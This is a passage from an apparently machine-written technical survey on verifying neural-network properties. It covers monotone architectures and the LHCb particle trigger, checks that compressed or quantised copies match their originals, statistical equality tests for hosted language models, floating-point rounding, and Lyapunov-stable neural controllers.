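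This design is too restrictive with ReLU because the network's slope can only increase, so it cannot represent a score that rises quickly at low incomes and then levels off. *Canonical Representations of Markovian Structural Causal Models* (2025) describes a fix by Runje and Shankaranarayana, who replace ReLU with activation functions that can also level off. *Advancing Constrained Monotonic Neural Networks* (2025) uses the sign of each weight to select the activation function, and proves that four such blocks are enough to approximate any monotone function.

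Min-max networks divide many linear functions with non-negative slopes into groups, take the maximum within each group, and then take the minimum of the results. The minimum allows a score to level off, as min(income, 3) does. These networks can in theory approximate any monotone function, but Liu and colleagues report that they do not work well in practice. *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (2026) proposes a more flexible version that places a small monotone network between the maximum and the minimum.

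A lattice is a table of outputs at the points of a grid, with interpolation in between. It is monotone if the entries never fall in the required direction, which developers can enforce with linear inequalities during training. According to *Measuring Learned Monotone Temporal Aggregation at Matched Admissibility* (2026), companies have used lattices in production ranking systems. With two grid values per input, a single table for 28 inputs needs 268 million entries, so deep lattice networks combine many smaller tables.

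Krasnov, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *Monotonic Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks*, apply the constraint to networks that learn a curve, rather than a single weight, for each connection. Their network is monotone for every setting of its parameters, so ordinary training methods work unchanged, and its accuracy is competitive with the best monotone networks. *Monotonicity as an Architectural Bias for Robust Language Models* (2026) imposes monotonicity on selected parts of language models and reports better robustness.

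Monotonicity can also make robustness easier to prove. If a score rises with income and falls with debt throughout a box, its minimum is at the corner with the lowest income and the highest debt. For the applicant with income 3 and debt 1, and a radius of 0.45, one calculation at that corner gives the exact minimum, 1.1. Interval bounds needed a split to prove this approval safe.

### The LHCb particle trigger

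LHCb is an experiment at the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator at CERN near Geneva. Its detector records proton collisions about 30 million times a second, which produces far more data than the experiment can store. Software called a trigger immediately decides which collisions to keep, and the rest are lost. One of the trigger's main tasks is finding particles that contain a beauty or charm quark. These particles typically travel about a centimetre before they decay, so the trigger looks for points away from the collision where the tracks of their decay products meet.

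Kitouni, Nolte and Williams (2021), in *Robust and Provably Monotonic Networks*, found that an ordinary network trained on simulated collisions learned to reject the most distant of these points. The network had fitted its data well, since very distant points in the simulation came more often from unwanted sources, such as particles striking detector material, than from the decays the physicists wanted. But the longest-lived particles are often the most interesting, and some theories of dark matter predict unknown particles that live longer still. Nobody can collect training examples of every such particle, so the physicists required the score to rise with distance from the collision and with transverse momentum, the part of a particle's momentum perpendicular to the beam.

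Their design starts with a network h whose Lipschitz constant in the ℓ1 norm is at most λ. The slope of h in each input then lies between −λ and λ. The full network adds λ times every input in the set I of inputs that must not lower the score:

f(x) = h(x) + λ · Σ x_i, summed over i in I.

The slope in each of those inputs now lies between 0 and 2λ, so it cannot be negative. The loan score has λ = 1 in this norm. With debt at 4, adding income to the score gives 3 at income 3 and 3.5 at income 4, so the score now rises. Adding income would also change many of the bank's decisions. Developers therefore include the extra term from the start of training, so that h can learn to cancel it where the score should stay flat.

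Kitouni and colleagues enforce the bound on h by rescaling each layer's weights during training. They replace ReLU with GroupSort, which sorts the numbers in a layer, because ReLU networks with such tightly limited weights cannot represent even simple functions such as |x|. The resulting network is small, with four inputs and three layers of width 20, and ran four times faster than the decision-tree model it replaced.

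Enforcing monotonicity only slightly lowered efficiency, the share of wanted decays that a model keeps. In a simplified version with two inputs, the monotone models kept a few percent fewer of the wanted decays overall, but their efficiency was almost constant across long lifetimes. The loss was also small for the full network on 24 beauty and 17 charm decays. The true loss may be smaller, since this comparison treats the simulation as perfect. Monotone decision trees gave the same guarantee, but their efficiency changed in sudden jumps, which complicates later measurements.

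LHCb adopted the design for Run 3, the data-taking period after its 2019–2022 upgrade, and extended it to a later stage of the trigger. *Applications of Lipschitz neural networks to the Run 3 LHCb trigger system* (Delaney, Schulte and colleagues, 2023) describes two networks for that stage. The two-track network is monotone in four of its nine inputs, and the three-track network in seven of its 17. On a type of decay left out of training, the two-track network kept more of the most distant candidates than an unconstrained network of the same size. Its efficiency still dropped at extreme distances, because the unconstrained inputs can make a distant candidate look like background.

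In July 2026, when these networks were still LHCb's main tool for selecting beauty particles, *Decorrelation of neural networks from particle lifetimes* (Albrecht, Bertolin and colleagues, 2026) described a further problem. Many studies need a trigger that is equally efficient for all long lifetimes, but lifetime is not an input to the networks, so their design cannot guarantee anything about it. The average number of visible collisions per crossing of the proton beams has also risen from 1.1 to 5.3, so the software more often combines tracks from different collisions into false candidates that appear long-lived. This can lead a network to give lower scores to real long-lived particles.

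For one simulated decay, the efficiency of the three-track network fell by 2.2 percentage points per picosecond at long lifetimes. Adding a penalty during training reduced the fall to about 0.7 ± 0.55 points per picosecond. Casais Vidal, Richardson and colleagues (2026) report in *Real-time lepton identification at LHCb in Run 3 using Lipschitz neural networks* that LHCb has also deployed Lipschitz networks to identify muons and electrons.

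### Verification after training

A developer can also train an ordinary network and check afterwards that it is monotonic. This method allows functions that a restriction on the signs of weights would exclude. For example, if s is income minus debt, the score ReLU(s) − 0.5 · ReLU(s − 2) contains a negative weight, but its slope with respect to income is 0, 1 or 0.5, so it never falls when income rises.

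Liu and colleagues search for the smallest slope anywhere in the input region. In the original loan network, the slope with respect to income is

z1 − 0.5 · z2,

where z1 is 1 if income exceeds debt, z2 is 1 if income exceeds 3, and both are otherwise 0. A solver for mixed-integer linear programs, which are optimisation problems in which some variables must be whole numbers, searches over the inputs and these switches together. Linear inequalities keep the two consistent: x1 − 3 ≤ z2, for example, forces z2 to be 1 when income exceeds 3. The solver finds a minimum of −0.5, for instance at income 3.5 and debt 4. A minimum of zero or more would have proved monotonicity for the whole region.

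The same check can guide training. The method penalises negative slopes at 1,024 random inputs per training step and then runs the solver on the finished network. If the proof fails, it multiplies the penalty's weight by ten and trains again. Checking a two-layer network with 100 neurons in its first layer took less than four seconds, but exact solutions become impractical at around 1,000 switches. For deeper networks, the method checks the layers two at a time and requires every pair to be monotone, which is stricter than necessary.

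Liu and colleagues compared methods on COMPAS, a dataset of people arrested in Florida, and on about half a million loans. For COMPAS, the predicted risk of reoffending had to rise with four counts of past offences. For the loans, the predicted risk of default had to rise with the number of bankruptcies and the debt-to-income ratio, and fall with credit score, income and length of employment.

| Method | Accuracy, COMPAS | Accuracy, loans | Parameters, loans |
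|---|---|---|---|
| Non-negative weights | 67.3% | 65.1% | 8,502 |
| Min-max network | 67.8% | 64.9% | 29,000 |
| Deep lattice network | 67.9% | 65.1% | 29,949 |
| Monotone decision trees (XGBoost) | 68.5% | 63.7% | not given |
| Penalty and verification | 68.8% | 65.2% | 8,502 |

The differences between the networks are small, especially on the loans. The comparison includes no unconstrained network, so it does not show how much requiring monotonicity reduces accuracy.

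Plots are a poor substitute for verifying monotonicity. For one person in the COMPAS dataset, the predicted risk behaved correctly when each count of past offences varied on its own, but lowering several counts together raised the predicted risk.

Bounds on slopes also work for networks without ReLU. Singh and colleagues describe a study of a network that predicts a person's income level from census data. It has 87 inputs and two hidden layers of ten neurons, with the smooth activation function tanh. For each of 100 people, the study let age, education, capital gains, capital losses and weekly hours vary together within a box, and bounded the network's slope in each of the five. If the bounds on an input's slope exclude zero, the network is monotone in that input throughout the box.

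Interval bounds took 0.079 seconds on average, but proved far fewer cases once the radius reached 0.05 standard deviations. Zonotopes, which track linear relations between quantities, took 12 seconds and worked well up to about 0.2. Pasado, a method that bounds several steps of the slope calculation together, took 39 seconds and still proved many cases between 0.2 and 0.6. At a radius of 0.4, a box can cover ages from 33 to 44 and working weeks from 35.5 to 45.4 hours. Each proof covers only one box and accepts a slope in either direction, so a network whose score rises with education for one person and falls for another could pass both checks.

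### Training on counterexamples

Ordinary training often produces networks that are far from monotone. Sivaraman and colleagues trained networks to predict the fuel economy of cars, which should fall as weight, engine size or power rises. A solver found counterexamples for up to half of the cars, such as a lighter but otherwise identical car with lower predicted fuel economy. On other datasets the share reached 98%.

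Their tool, COMET, adds such counterexamples to the training data. For each training example, the solver changes only the monotone inputs and finds the worst violation in each direction. In classification, COMET gives the new examples the same label as the original. In regression, it gives the original and the two new examples the average of their predicted values. It then retrains the network and repeats the search. This removed 62% of the counterexamples in the test data on average, so it does not guarantee monotonicity, but it can improve accuracy. When predicted house prices in Boston had to fall as the crime rate rose, the mean squared error dropped from 14.37 to 11.66, although results varied by about as much between splits of the data.

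COMET guarantees monotonicity by correcting each prediction at run time. It can replace an applicant's score with the highest score the network gives for the same or a lower income, with all other inputs unchanged. At income 4 and debt 4, this raises the loan score from −0.5 to 0. The corrected score is monotone because a higher income only adds candidates for the maximum. In the tests, the correction changed accuracy very little. The solver has to run for every prediction and can take a few seconds, which is acceptable for a loan application but too slow for the LHCb trigger.

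### Relations that are not monotone

Many real relations rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. Sivaraman and colleagues warn that people can use their method to impose monotonicity where it does not belong. One of their tests required the predicted risk of heart disease to rise with resting blood pressure. The same rule would be wrong for a model of a patient's overall risk, since very low blood pressure can also be a sign of serious illness. A developer can apply the requirement only where it makes sense, such as to normal and high readings, or leave the input unconstrained.

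A monotonicity requirement can be right even when it conflicts with the data. In LHCb's simulation, the most distant candidates were usually background, but the physicists still required higher scores for them because they would rather store a false candidate than lose a new particle. A lender could likewise decide that a higher income must never count against an applicant, even if some high earners in its records defaulted more often and the model would fit those records less well as a result.

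The condition that all other inputs stay the same is a more serious limitation. Kitouni and colleagues mention an extreme case where one input is always the negative of another, so no real example can raise both. In lending, a pay rise changes an applicant's income and debt-to-income ratio together, and the applicant may also ask for a larger loan. A score that is monotone in income can still fall then. To rule this out, a lender has to specify which inputs change together and check those combined changes.

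## Equivalence: a compressed network compared with its original

Monotonicity compares two runs of one network, while equivalence compares two networks on the same input. Usually these are a trained network and a smaller copy of it. Developers make such copies because large networks learn well but need a lot of memory, time and electricity to run. Three methods are common:

- pruning removes individual weights or whole neurons;
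- quantisation stores each weight with fewer bits, for example 8 instead of 32;
- distillation trains a new, smaller network to imitate the outputs of the original.

Developers usually accept a compressed copy if its accuracy on test data is close to the original's. But networks with nearly the same accuracy can still disagree on many inputs, as D'Amour and colleagues found with their 50 image classifiers. Li and Li (2025) warn in *MUC-G4* that compression can also introduce weaknesses such as adversarial examples.

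### Two definitions

Let f be the original network, f′ the copy and X a region of inputs. The networks are equivalent within tolerance d if

for all x in X: ‖f(x) − f′(x)‖ ≤ d.

With the ℓ∞ norm, this means that no output differs by more than d. For classifiers, the more natural requirement is top-1 equivalence, where f and f′ give the same top class for every x in X.

Neither property implies the other. Multiplying all of a classifier's scores by ten preserves every predicted class but changes the outputs a great deal, while a tiny change in the scores can alter the predicted class if the top two scores are almost tied. As Matos, de Lima Filho and colleagues note in *Counterexample Guided Neural Network Quantization Refinement*, top-1 equivalence is transitive, but equivalence within a tolerance is not. If a developer compresses a network twice and each step preserves the top class, the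 final network has the same top class as the original, but two steps that each stay within 0.05 guarantee only a tolerance of 0.1.

The loan network shows the difference between the definitions. Pruning its second unit leaves

g′(x1, x2) = ReLU(x1 − x2).

The copy's score exceeds the original's by 0.5 · ReLU(x1 − 3), which is at most 0.5 because income is at most 4. The networks are therefore equivalent within tolerance 0.5, but not in their decisions. An applicant with income 4 and debt 2.8 scores 0.7 on the original and 1.2 on the copy, so a refusal becomes an approval. Decisions change within a triangle that covers about 1.6% of the input region.

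Pruning changes which other properties hold. The original approves nobody with a debt of 3 or more, but the copy gives an applicant with income 4 and debt 3 a score of 1 and approves the loan. But the copy's score never falls as income rises, so pruning has removed the original's monotonicity fault.

A developer who needs the copy to keep only one property can check that property again. Li and Li's method reduces the work by reusing the original's proof. It records which combinations of ReLU states made a violation impossible, reduces each combination to its smallest contradictory part, and tests whether that part is still contradictory in the copy. For debts of 3 or more, one such part is "the first ReLU is off", because the score then cannot reach 1. This remains true after pruning, so the verifier only has to examine the case where the first ReLU is on, where it finds the applicant with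 income 4 and debt 3.

### Differential verification

To prove equivalence within a tolerance, a verifier can join the original and compressed networks into a product network and bound the difference between their outputs. Interval bounds computed separately for each network are too loose here, as they were for monotonicity. They give a range of −4.5 to 4 for g − g′, which lies between −0.5 and 0.

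Differential verification instead tracks the difference through both networks, layer by layer. Paulsen and colleagues introduced the idea in 2020. Teuber, Kern and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Differential Verification*, combine it with zonotopes, which express every quantity as a centre plus multiples of shared unknowns between −1 and 1. For the loan network, income is 2 + 2·e1 and debt is 2 + 2·e2, so

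x1 − x2 = 2·e1 − 2·e2.

Multiplying by weights and adding constants keeps this form exact, and so does a ReLU whose input is always positive or always negative. If the input can have either sign, the verifier approximates the ReLU with a straight line, as in linear bound propagation, and adds a new unknown to cover the error. This turns ReLU(x1 − 3) into 0.125 + 0.5·e1 + 0.375·e3, and ReLU(x1 − x2) into 1 + e1 − e2 + e4.

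The copy contains the same first ReLU, but an ordinary analysis gives it a separate error term, e5. Subtracting the two networks' zonotopes leaves e4 − e5, which ranges from −2 to 2. The resulting bounds on g − g′ are −2.5 and 2.375, tighter than the interval bounds but still much too loose.

A differential zonotope avoids this by storing the difference, Δ, separately. It starts at zero because both networks receive the same input. Suppose a layer has weights W and constants b in the original, and W′ and b′ in the copy. If h′ stands for the values that enter this layer in the copy, the new difference is

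W·Δ + (W − W′)·h′ + (b − b′).

The first term carries the existing difference forward, and the other two add the effect of the changed weights and constants. At a ReLU, the rule depends on the possible signs of its input in each network. If both inputs are always positive, Δ stays the same. If both can have either sign, the method uses the fact that ReLU(a) − ReLU(b) lies between 0 and a − b.

In the loan network, pruning changes only one output weight, from −0.5 to 0. The difference is therefore zero until the last layer, which adds

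−0.5 · (0.125 + 0.5·e1 + 0.375·e3).

This lies between −0.5 and 0.375, so the verifier has proved a tolerance of 0.5 without splitting the inputs. Teuber and colleagues' tool, VeryDiff, splits the input region only when the bounds are too weak.

Differential zonotopes help considerably on real networks. For a pruned classifier of handwritten digits with d = 1, VeryDiff proved equivalence in 352 cases with them and in 23 without them. α,β-CROWN, working on a product network, proved equivalence in 175 cases. It found more counterexamples than VeryDiff (110 against 62), probably because it has a better search for them. Across nine comparisons with other tools on this kind of property, VeryDiff's median speed-up was more than 10-fold in eight and 4.5-fold in the ninth.

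### Top-1 equivalence and confidence

The same method does not help with top-1 equivalence. On the digit classifiers, VeryDiff proved 885 cases with differential zonotopes and 895 without them, because the extra calculations took time and rarely settled a case. In the loan network, for example, knowing that the two scores differ by at most 0.5 does not settle the decision if the original score may be 0.99. It does if the original score is below 0.5, because the copy's score must then be below 1.

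Teuber and colleagues therefore add a confidence threshold κ, as Athavale and colleagues did for global robustness. A classifier usually converts its scores z into probabilities with the softmax function, which divides e^(z_i) by the sum of e^(z_j) over all classes j. The new property requires the copy to give the same class as the original wherever the original's top probability is at least κ, regardless of the copy's own confidence.

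A probability of at least κ for class i implies that

z_i − z_j ≥ ln(κ / (1 − κ)) for every other class j.

For κ = 0.9, the top score leads every other score by at least ln 9, or about 2.2. If a differential zonotope shows that no score changes by as much as 1.1, the class cannot change. Requiring this lead is a linear condition, which is easier for the solver to handle, but with more than two classes it also admits some inputs below the confidence threshold. With five classes, the original's confidence can be as low as 69%. The proofs remain valid because they cover more inputs than necessary, but the verifier has to check that each counterexample meets the threshold.

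The main test concerned particle jets, which are sprays of particles from collisions at the Large Hadron Collider. A network could help the first stage of a trigger sort jets into five classes, but it must be very small because that stage runs on custom hardware with strict time limits. Teuber and colleagues trained four networks with 40 to 160 hidden neurons, removed between 10% and 50% of the neurons, and retrained briefly, which gave 40 pruned networks. They checked each one on five boxes of inputs, extending from 0.1 to 3 standard deviations, and at eight confidence thresholds from 0.5 to 0.9999999.

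Of the 1,600 resulting questions, 1,427 had a counterexample. Many of these counterexamples are unsurprising, since 17 of the 40 networks had lost at least 18 percentage points of accuracy. The other 23 stayed within about one point of the original. VeryDiff proved 77 cases, compared with 18 for α,β-CROWN, and was 324.5 times as fast at the median on cases both solved.

Differential zonotopes explain only part of this advantage, because VeryDiff proved 73 cases without them. They mattered most at useful thresholds such as 0.9 and 0.99. For one network that had lost 10% of its neurons and about 0.1 points of accuracy, VeryDiff proved the property for κ = 0.9 in five minutes. Without differential zonotopes, it covered only 19% of the input region in ten minutes.

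The method works best when the networks have similar weights and few layers. In tests on rice-grain classifiers, the speed-up shrank as pruning and retraining moved the weights further apart. As with global robustness, a very high threshold such as 0.9999999 may exclude almost every input.

### Choosing the number of bits

Quantisation changes nearly every weight a little. In a common scheme, m is the largest absolute weight in a layer and n the number of bits. The step size is

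q = 2m / (2^n − 1).

The computer divides each weight by q, rounds to the nearest whole number and limits the result to between −2^(n−1) and 2^(n−1) − 1. When the network runs, it multiplies the stored number by q. With eight bits, the loan network's output weights of 1 and −0.5 become about 0.996 and −0.502. An applicant with income 2.5 and debt 1.5, who had scored exactly 1, now scores 0.996 and is refused. Using more bits does not fully solve this, because the first weight always comes out slightly below 1 in this scheme. Top-1 equivalence over a whole input region is often too strict a requirement.

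Matos, Bessa and colleagues (2022), in *CEG4N*, look for equivalence only in boxes around chosen examples, and try to use as few bits as possible there. Their tool repeats three steps:

1. A genetic algorithm, which improves candidate solutions by random variation and selection, proposes a number of bits for each layer. The copy must agree with the original on a stored list of inputs.
2. A verifier checks whether the two networks agree throughout the boxes.
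3. If the verifier finds a counterexample, the tool adds it to the list and searches again. Otherwise it returns the copy.

In the 2022 experiments, every successful run needed only one round. A small network that identifies iris flowers needed four bits per weight in one layer and three in the other. For two small classifiers of handwritten digits, the tool succeeded when at most ten of the 784 pixels could change, but ran out of time when all of them could.

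The boxes surrounded only one example per class, and the proofs guaranteed little elsewhere. The iris network's accuracy fell from 93.3% to 83.3% despite the proved equivalence. GPFQ, a method without such a guarantee, reached only 23.3% on this network. On one of the digit classifiers, GPFQ reached 91.3%, compared with 86.7% for the copy proved equivalent and 92.0% for the original. The 2023 journal version allows wider comparisons, with two different verifiers, and prioritizes saving bits in the largest layers.

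An earlier experiment shows how irregular the effects of quantisation can be. *Verifying Quantized Neural Networks using SMT-Based Model Checking* (2021) reports robustness checks on a network with four flower measurements as inputs, seven hidden neurons and three species as outputs. Each property requires the correct species throughout a box around a typical flower. The researchers checked 27 properties at every width from 6 to 32 bits. Ten of them changed at least once:

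| Species and box size (% of input range) | 6 bits | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12–31 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setosa, 40 | holds | holds | fails | holds | holds | holds | holds | holds |
| Setosa, 50 | holds | holds | fails | fails | fails | fails | fails | holds |
| Versicolor, 20 | holds | fails | holds | holds | holds | holds | holds | holds |
| Versicolor, 30 | holds | fails | holds | holds | holds | holds | holds | holds |
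| Versicolor, 40 | holds | fails | holds | fails | fails | fails | holds | holds |
| Versicolor, 50 | holds | fails | fails | fails | fails | fails | fails | fails |
| Virginica, 20 | holds | fails | holds | holds | holds | holds | holds | holds |
| Virginica, 30 | holds | fails | holds | holds | holds | holds | holds | holds |
| Virginica, 40 | holds | fails | holds | holds | fails | holds | holds | holds |
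| Virginica, 50 | holds | fails | fails | fails | fails | fails | fails | fails |

Every change in a row proves that two versions of the network are not top-1 equivalent, because one of them misclassifies a flower that the other gets right. Matching results do not prove equivalence, since two versions can fail on different flowers. The 6-bit network passes every check but the 7-bit network fails eight of these ten, so more bits do not always help. Most of the changes probably concern boxes that reach almost exactly to the boundary between two species, where a small shift in the weights is enough to change the result. From 12 bits upwards, only one property changes.

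### Language models

Language models are much too large for these proofs, so researchers compare the original and the compressed copy on sample inputs. *Accuracy Is Not All You Need* (Dutta et al., 2024) counts flips, answers that change from right to wrong or from wrong to right after compression, and finds that they can be common even when accuracy hardly changes. Suppose a model answers 700 of 1,000 questions correctly, and quantisation spoils 50 correct answers but fixes 50 wrong ones. Accuracy is still 70%, but one answer in ten has flipped. A company that has tested its product on the original model would notice the difference.

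Users of an online service often cannot make this comparison directly. A provider may offer a model whose weights are public but run a quantised or otherwise altered version to save money. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) presents a statistical test for such changes. The user sends the same prompts to the service and to a trusted copy of the published model, collects several answers from each, and tests whether both sets could come from the same probability distribution.

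Their test uses the maximum mean discrepancy. Let k(a, b) measure how similar two answers are, for example by counting the positions at which their text agrees. If a and a′ are answers from the service, and b and b′ are answers from the trusted copy, the squared discrepancy is

average k(a, a′) + average k(b, b′) − 2 · average k(a, b).

The test statistic is near zero when answers from different sources resemble each other as much as answers from the same source do. With an average of ten answers per prompt, the test had a median power of 77.4%, so it detected a typical alteration about three times in four. In the summer of 2024, the researchers applied it to 31 commercial services offering four of Meta's Llama models, and 11 gave answers from a different distribution than the published weights did.

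Such a result does not show that the service is worse or that the provider is dishonest, since a software fault can also change the distribution. Passing the test is weak evidence of equality, because the test covers only the chosen prompts. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai et al., 2025) found that tests based on text alone have trouble detecting subtle changes such as quantisation, or a substitute used for only some requests. Access to the model's word probabilities makes detection easier, but many services do not offer it.

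Even a network with unchanged weights can give different answers to the same prompt. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab sent one prompt 1,000 times to a Qwen model set to choose the most probable word at every step, and received 80 different answers. The server processed requests in batches of varying size, which changed the order of its additions and therefore the rounding. After they rewrote the calculations so that the order no longer depended on the batch, all 1,000 answers were the same.

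### Real numbers and floating-point programs

The order of addition matters because computers store most fractions as floating-point numbers, which keep only a limited number of digits. In the usual 64-bit format, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A proof about a network on real numbers treats these sums as equal, but two programs that implement the same network may not be equivalent if they add numbers in different orders.

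Rounding can also break a property that holds in exact arithmetic. Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, give the example of SoftSign, the activation function x / (|x| + 1). It always rises with x in exact arithmetic, but in 32-bit arithmetic it gives 0.9375 for x = 15 and about 0.93749994 for the slightly larger x = 15.00000286. A network that uses SoftSign could therefore fail a monotonicity check even if it is monotonic in exact arithmetic.

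Teuber and colleagues acknowledge that no available equivalence tool, including their own, comes with a rigorous argument that its proofs still hold under rounding, so they left quantised networks out of their tests. Rounding the verifier's bounds outwards is not enough, because rounding errors also occur in the deployed network.

The alternative is to verify the program instead of the formula. One of the verifiers in CEG4N does this by translating both networks into C code and reasoning about the code's arithmetic. That code stores the weights with few bits but calculates in double precision, so the proof would not apply to a chip that calculates with small whole numbers.

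Verifying such code is also much harder. Manino and colleagues tested eight software verifiers on 912 C programs, ranging from single activation functions to networks with 170,000 parameters. On average, the tools gave a correct verdict on 11% of the programs and a wrong one on 3%, so about one verdict in five was wrong. The tools could not reliably handle more than one layer at a time. They have improved since the first version of the collection appeared in 2023. The annual software verification competition has included the programs since its 2026 edition.

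## Stability: a neural network steering a physical system

Unlike the networks in the previous sections, a controller changes its next input with each output. For example, a network that balances a pendulum may run 20 times a second, and the torque it applies in each run changes the angle it receives in the next. An error that is harmless in one run can therefore die away over the following runs or grow until the pendulum falls.

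Besides the settling of a machine, the word "stability" has two other technical meanings that are easy to confuse with it.

### Three meanings of stability

Lyapunov stability, named after the Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov, is a property of a system that changes over time. Let x_t be the state at step t, a list of numbers such as angles and speeds, and let the function f give the next state, so that x_{t+1} = f(x_t). An equilibrium is a state x* with f(x*) = x*, which the system never leaves unless something pushes it. The equilibrium is stable if

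for every a > 0 there is a b > 0 such that ‖x_0 − x*‖ ≤ b implies ‖x_t − x*‖ ≤ a for all t.

In words, the system stays within any chosen distance of x* if it starts close enough. If it also converges to x* from every nearby start, the equilibrium is asymptotically stable, which makes precise the requirement that a machine settles.

Algorithmic stability is a property of a training procedure. In a definition that Bousquet and Elisseeff published in 2002, a procedure A is uniformly stable with constant β if, for every training set S, every example i in S and every possible example z,

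|ℓ(A(S), z) − ℓ(A(S without i), z)| ≤ β.

For instance, a procedure that predicts the average of m numbers between 0 and 1 has β = 1/m when the loss is the absolute error. If β shrinks this fast as the training set grows, the loss on the training examples is a good estimate of the loss on new ones. Differential privacy also compares training with and without one record, but does so to protect privacy.

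Numerical stability means that a computation does not amplify rounding errors. Let f̂ be a program that computes f with rounding, and η the relative error of a single rounding. The program is stable if, for every input x, there is an x̃ with

f̂(x) = f(x̃) and |x̃ − x| ≤ C · η · |x|,

where C is a moderate constant. The program then gives the exact answer for an input very close to the right one. The formula (1 − cos x)/x² fails this test. For x = 10⁻⁸, a computer with 64-bit arithmetic rounds cos x to 1 and returns 0, although the true value is about 0.5. The equivalent formula 2 · sin²(x/2)/x² gives 0.5.

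### A controller with one input

Suppose the state is a single number x that grows by 20% per step without control. The controller adds a correction u:

x_{t+1} = 1.2 · x_t + u, with u = −0.6 · clip(x_t, −1, 1).

The clip function returns its input, but never less than −1 or more than 1, so the correction is never larger than 0.6. A network with two ReLUs can compute it exactly:

u = 0.6 − 0.6 · ReLU(x + 1) + 0.6 · ReLU(x − 1).

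Between −1 and 1, the next state is 0.6x, so the state shrinks by 40% per step. Above 1, the next state is 1.2x − 0.6. Starting from 2, the state moves to 1.8, 1.56, 1.27 and 0.93, then quickly approaches 0. A state of 3 stays at 3, so 3 is a second equilibrium. Above 3, the state grows without bound, because its distance from 3 increases by 20% per step. Below −3, it diverges in the same way in the negative direction.

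The region of attraction of an equilibrium is the set of starting states from which the system converges to it. For the equilibrium at 0, this is every state strictly between −3 and 3. No other controller with the same limit on its correction could achieve a larger region, because at 3 the state grows by 0.6 per step and the largest correction only cancels that growth.

With one variable, a person can follow every path by hand. For larger systems, a Lyapunov function avoids having to follow any paths. It assigns each state a number V(x), comparable to an amount of energy, that falls at every step. Let S be a bounded set of states around x*. The conditions are

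- V(x*) = 0, and V(x) > 0 for every other x in S;
- V(f(x)) ≤ (1 − q) · V(x) for every x in S;
- f(x) is in S for every x in S.

The constant q, between 0 and 1, is the minimum fraction by which V must shrink at each step. After t steps, V is at most (1 − q)^t times its initial value, so the system converges to x* from every point in S, which means that S lies inside the region of attraction. These conditions involve only one step at a time, so a verifier can check them like any other precondition and postcondition.

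In the example, V(x) = x² works. It falls for every non-zero state strictly between −3 and 3. A fixed q makes the provable region smaller, because near 3 the state moves very slowly. With q = 0.1, V falls fast enough only up to |x| ≈ 2.39. If V fails somewhere, that does not prove the system unstable, because a different V might succeed.

### Training the controller and the Lyapunov function together

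For most machines nobody knows a suitable V in advance. In *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback*, Yang, Dai and colleagues (2024) train V at the same time as the controller. Their main examples are a pendulum that has to swing up and balance, and a four-rotor drone (a quadrotor) simplified to move in a vertical plane.

Each example has a state-feedback version, in which the controller receives the exact state, and an output-feedback version, in which it receives only measurements. The measurements are the pendulum's angle without its speed, or six distances from a laser scanner on the drone. A second network, the observer, then estimates the state, and the verifier has to treat the observer's error as part of the state. This raises the number of variables for the pendulum from two to four.

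The networks are tiny. The pendulum's controller has four layers of eight neurons, and the quadrotor's has two. The motors are also weak in the harder tasks. Earlier studies let the pendulum's motor exert up to 8.15 times gravity's largest torque on the pendulum. The output-feedback version here allows a third of gravity's largest torque, which is too little to hold the pendulum horizontal.

The first condition on V needs no checking because the form of V guarantees it. For a network φ, a trainable matrix R and a small positive constant c,

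V(x) = |φ(x) − φ(x*)| + ‖(c·I + RᵀR)(x − x*)‖₁,

where I is the identity matrix. Both terms are zero at x*, and the second is positive everywhere else. For the quadrotor a simpler quadratic function was enough. *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions* (2026) uses more flexible networks that are also positive by construction, and enlarges the proved region afterwards without retraining.

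Training repeats two steps:

1. Projected gradient descent searches for states at which V does not fall fast enough or the next state leaves the permitted box.
2. The training procedure adjusts the controller, V and any observer to reduce the violations at all the states found so far.

Another loss term rewards low values of V at chosen states that the region should include. Without it, training could meet the conditions by shrinking the region to almost nothing. Earlier methods ran a slow exact solver in every round to find counterexamples. Yang and colleagues found that the faster search was good enough, so the verifier only has to run after training.

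### What the verifier checks

The region S is the part of a box B where V is below a level ρ. Verifiers work best on boxes, and the shape of S depends on the trained V. Yang and colleagues therefore check a statement about the whole box:

for every x in B: V(x) ≥ ρ, or else V(f(x)) ≤ (1 − q) · V(x) and f(x) is in B.

In the one-variable example, with B from −4 to 4, q = 0.1 and ρ = 4, the proof covers the states between −2 and 2. V rises when the state 3.5 moves to 3.6, but the statement doesn't apply there because V(3.5) = 12.25 exceeds ρ. Repeating the check with different values of ρ would raise it to about 5.7, the highest possible value for this q.

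Earlier formulations required V to fall throughout B, so the state 3.5 would have been a counterexample. Under that requirement, the search always found such counterexamples during training for the quadrotor, so no proof was possible. The new requirement removed this obstacle.

Stability is hardest to prove close to the equilibrium, because V and its decrease both approach zero there. With separate interval bounds, any box that contains the equilibrium fails, however small, because the highest V after the step is positive and the lowest V before it is zero. Yang and colleagues adapted α,β-CROWN to split the box at the equilibrium and to handle functions such as sine and cosine. According to *Region of Attraction Estimate Learning and Verification for Nonlinear Systems* (2025), some other checks prove stability only outside a small neighbourhood of the equilibrium. A system that passes such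 a check could still stay near its target without settling. *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026) treats the neighbourhood separately, using a linear approximation of a levitated iron ball's dynamics, and uses a solver for the remaining states.

A mistake in describing the region can also invalidate the result. Yang and colleagues found such a mistake in the code of an earlier study. The code was meant to check a six-dimensional box except for a tiny cube at its centre, but it left out every state with any coordinate close to zero, which is almost half the box. After the study's developers corrected the code, training no longer succeeded on that system.

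### Sizes and times

*Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2024) applies certified training to the same problem. The method divides B into small boxes, minimises an upper bound on the violation in each, and splits any box for which the property cannot be proved. The verifier later starts from these boxes instead of the whole of B. The table gives verification times and the volumes of the proved regions, which are comparable only within a row.

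| System | Variables | Time, Yang | Region, Yang | Time, Shi | Region, Shi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, exact state | 2 | 33 s | 239 | 1.8 s | 505 |
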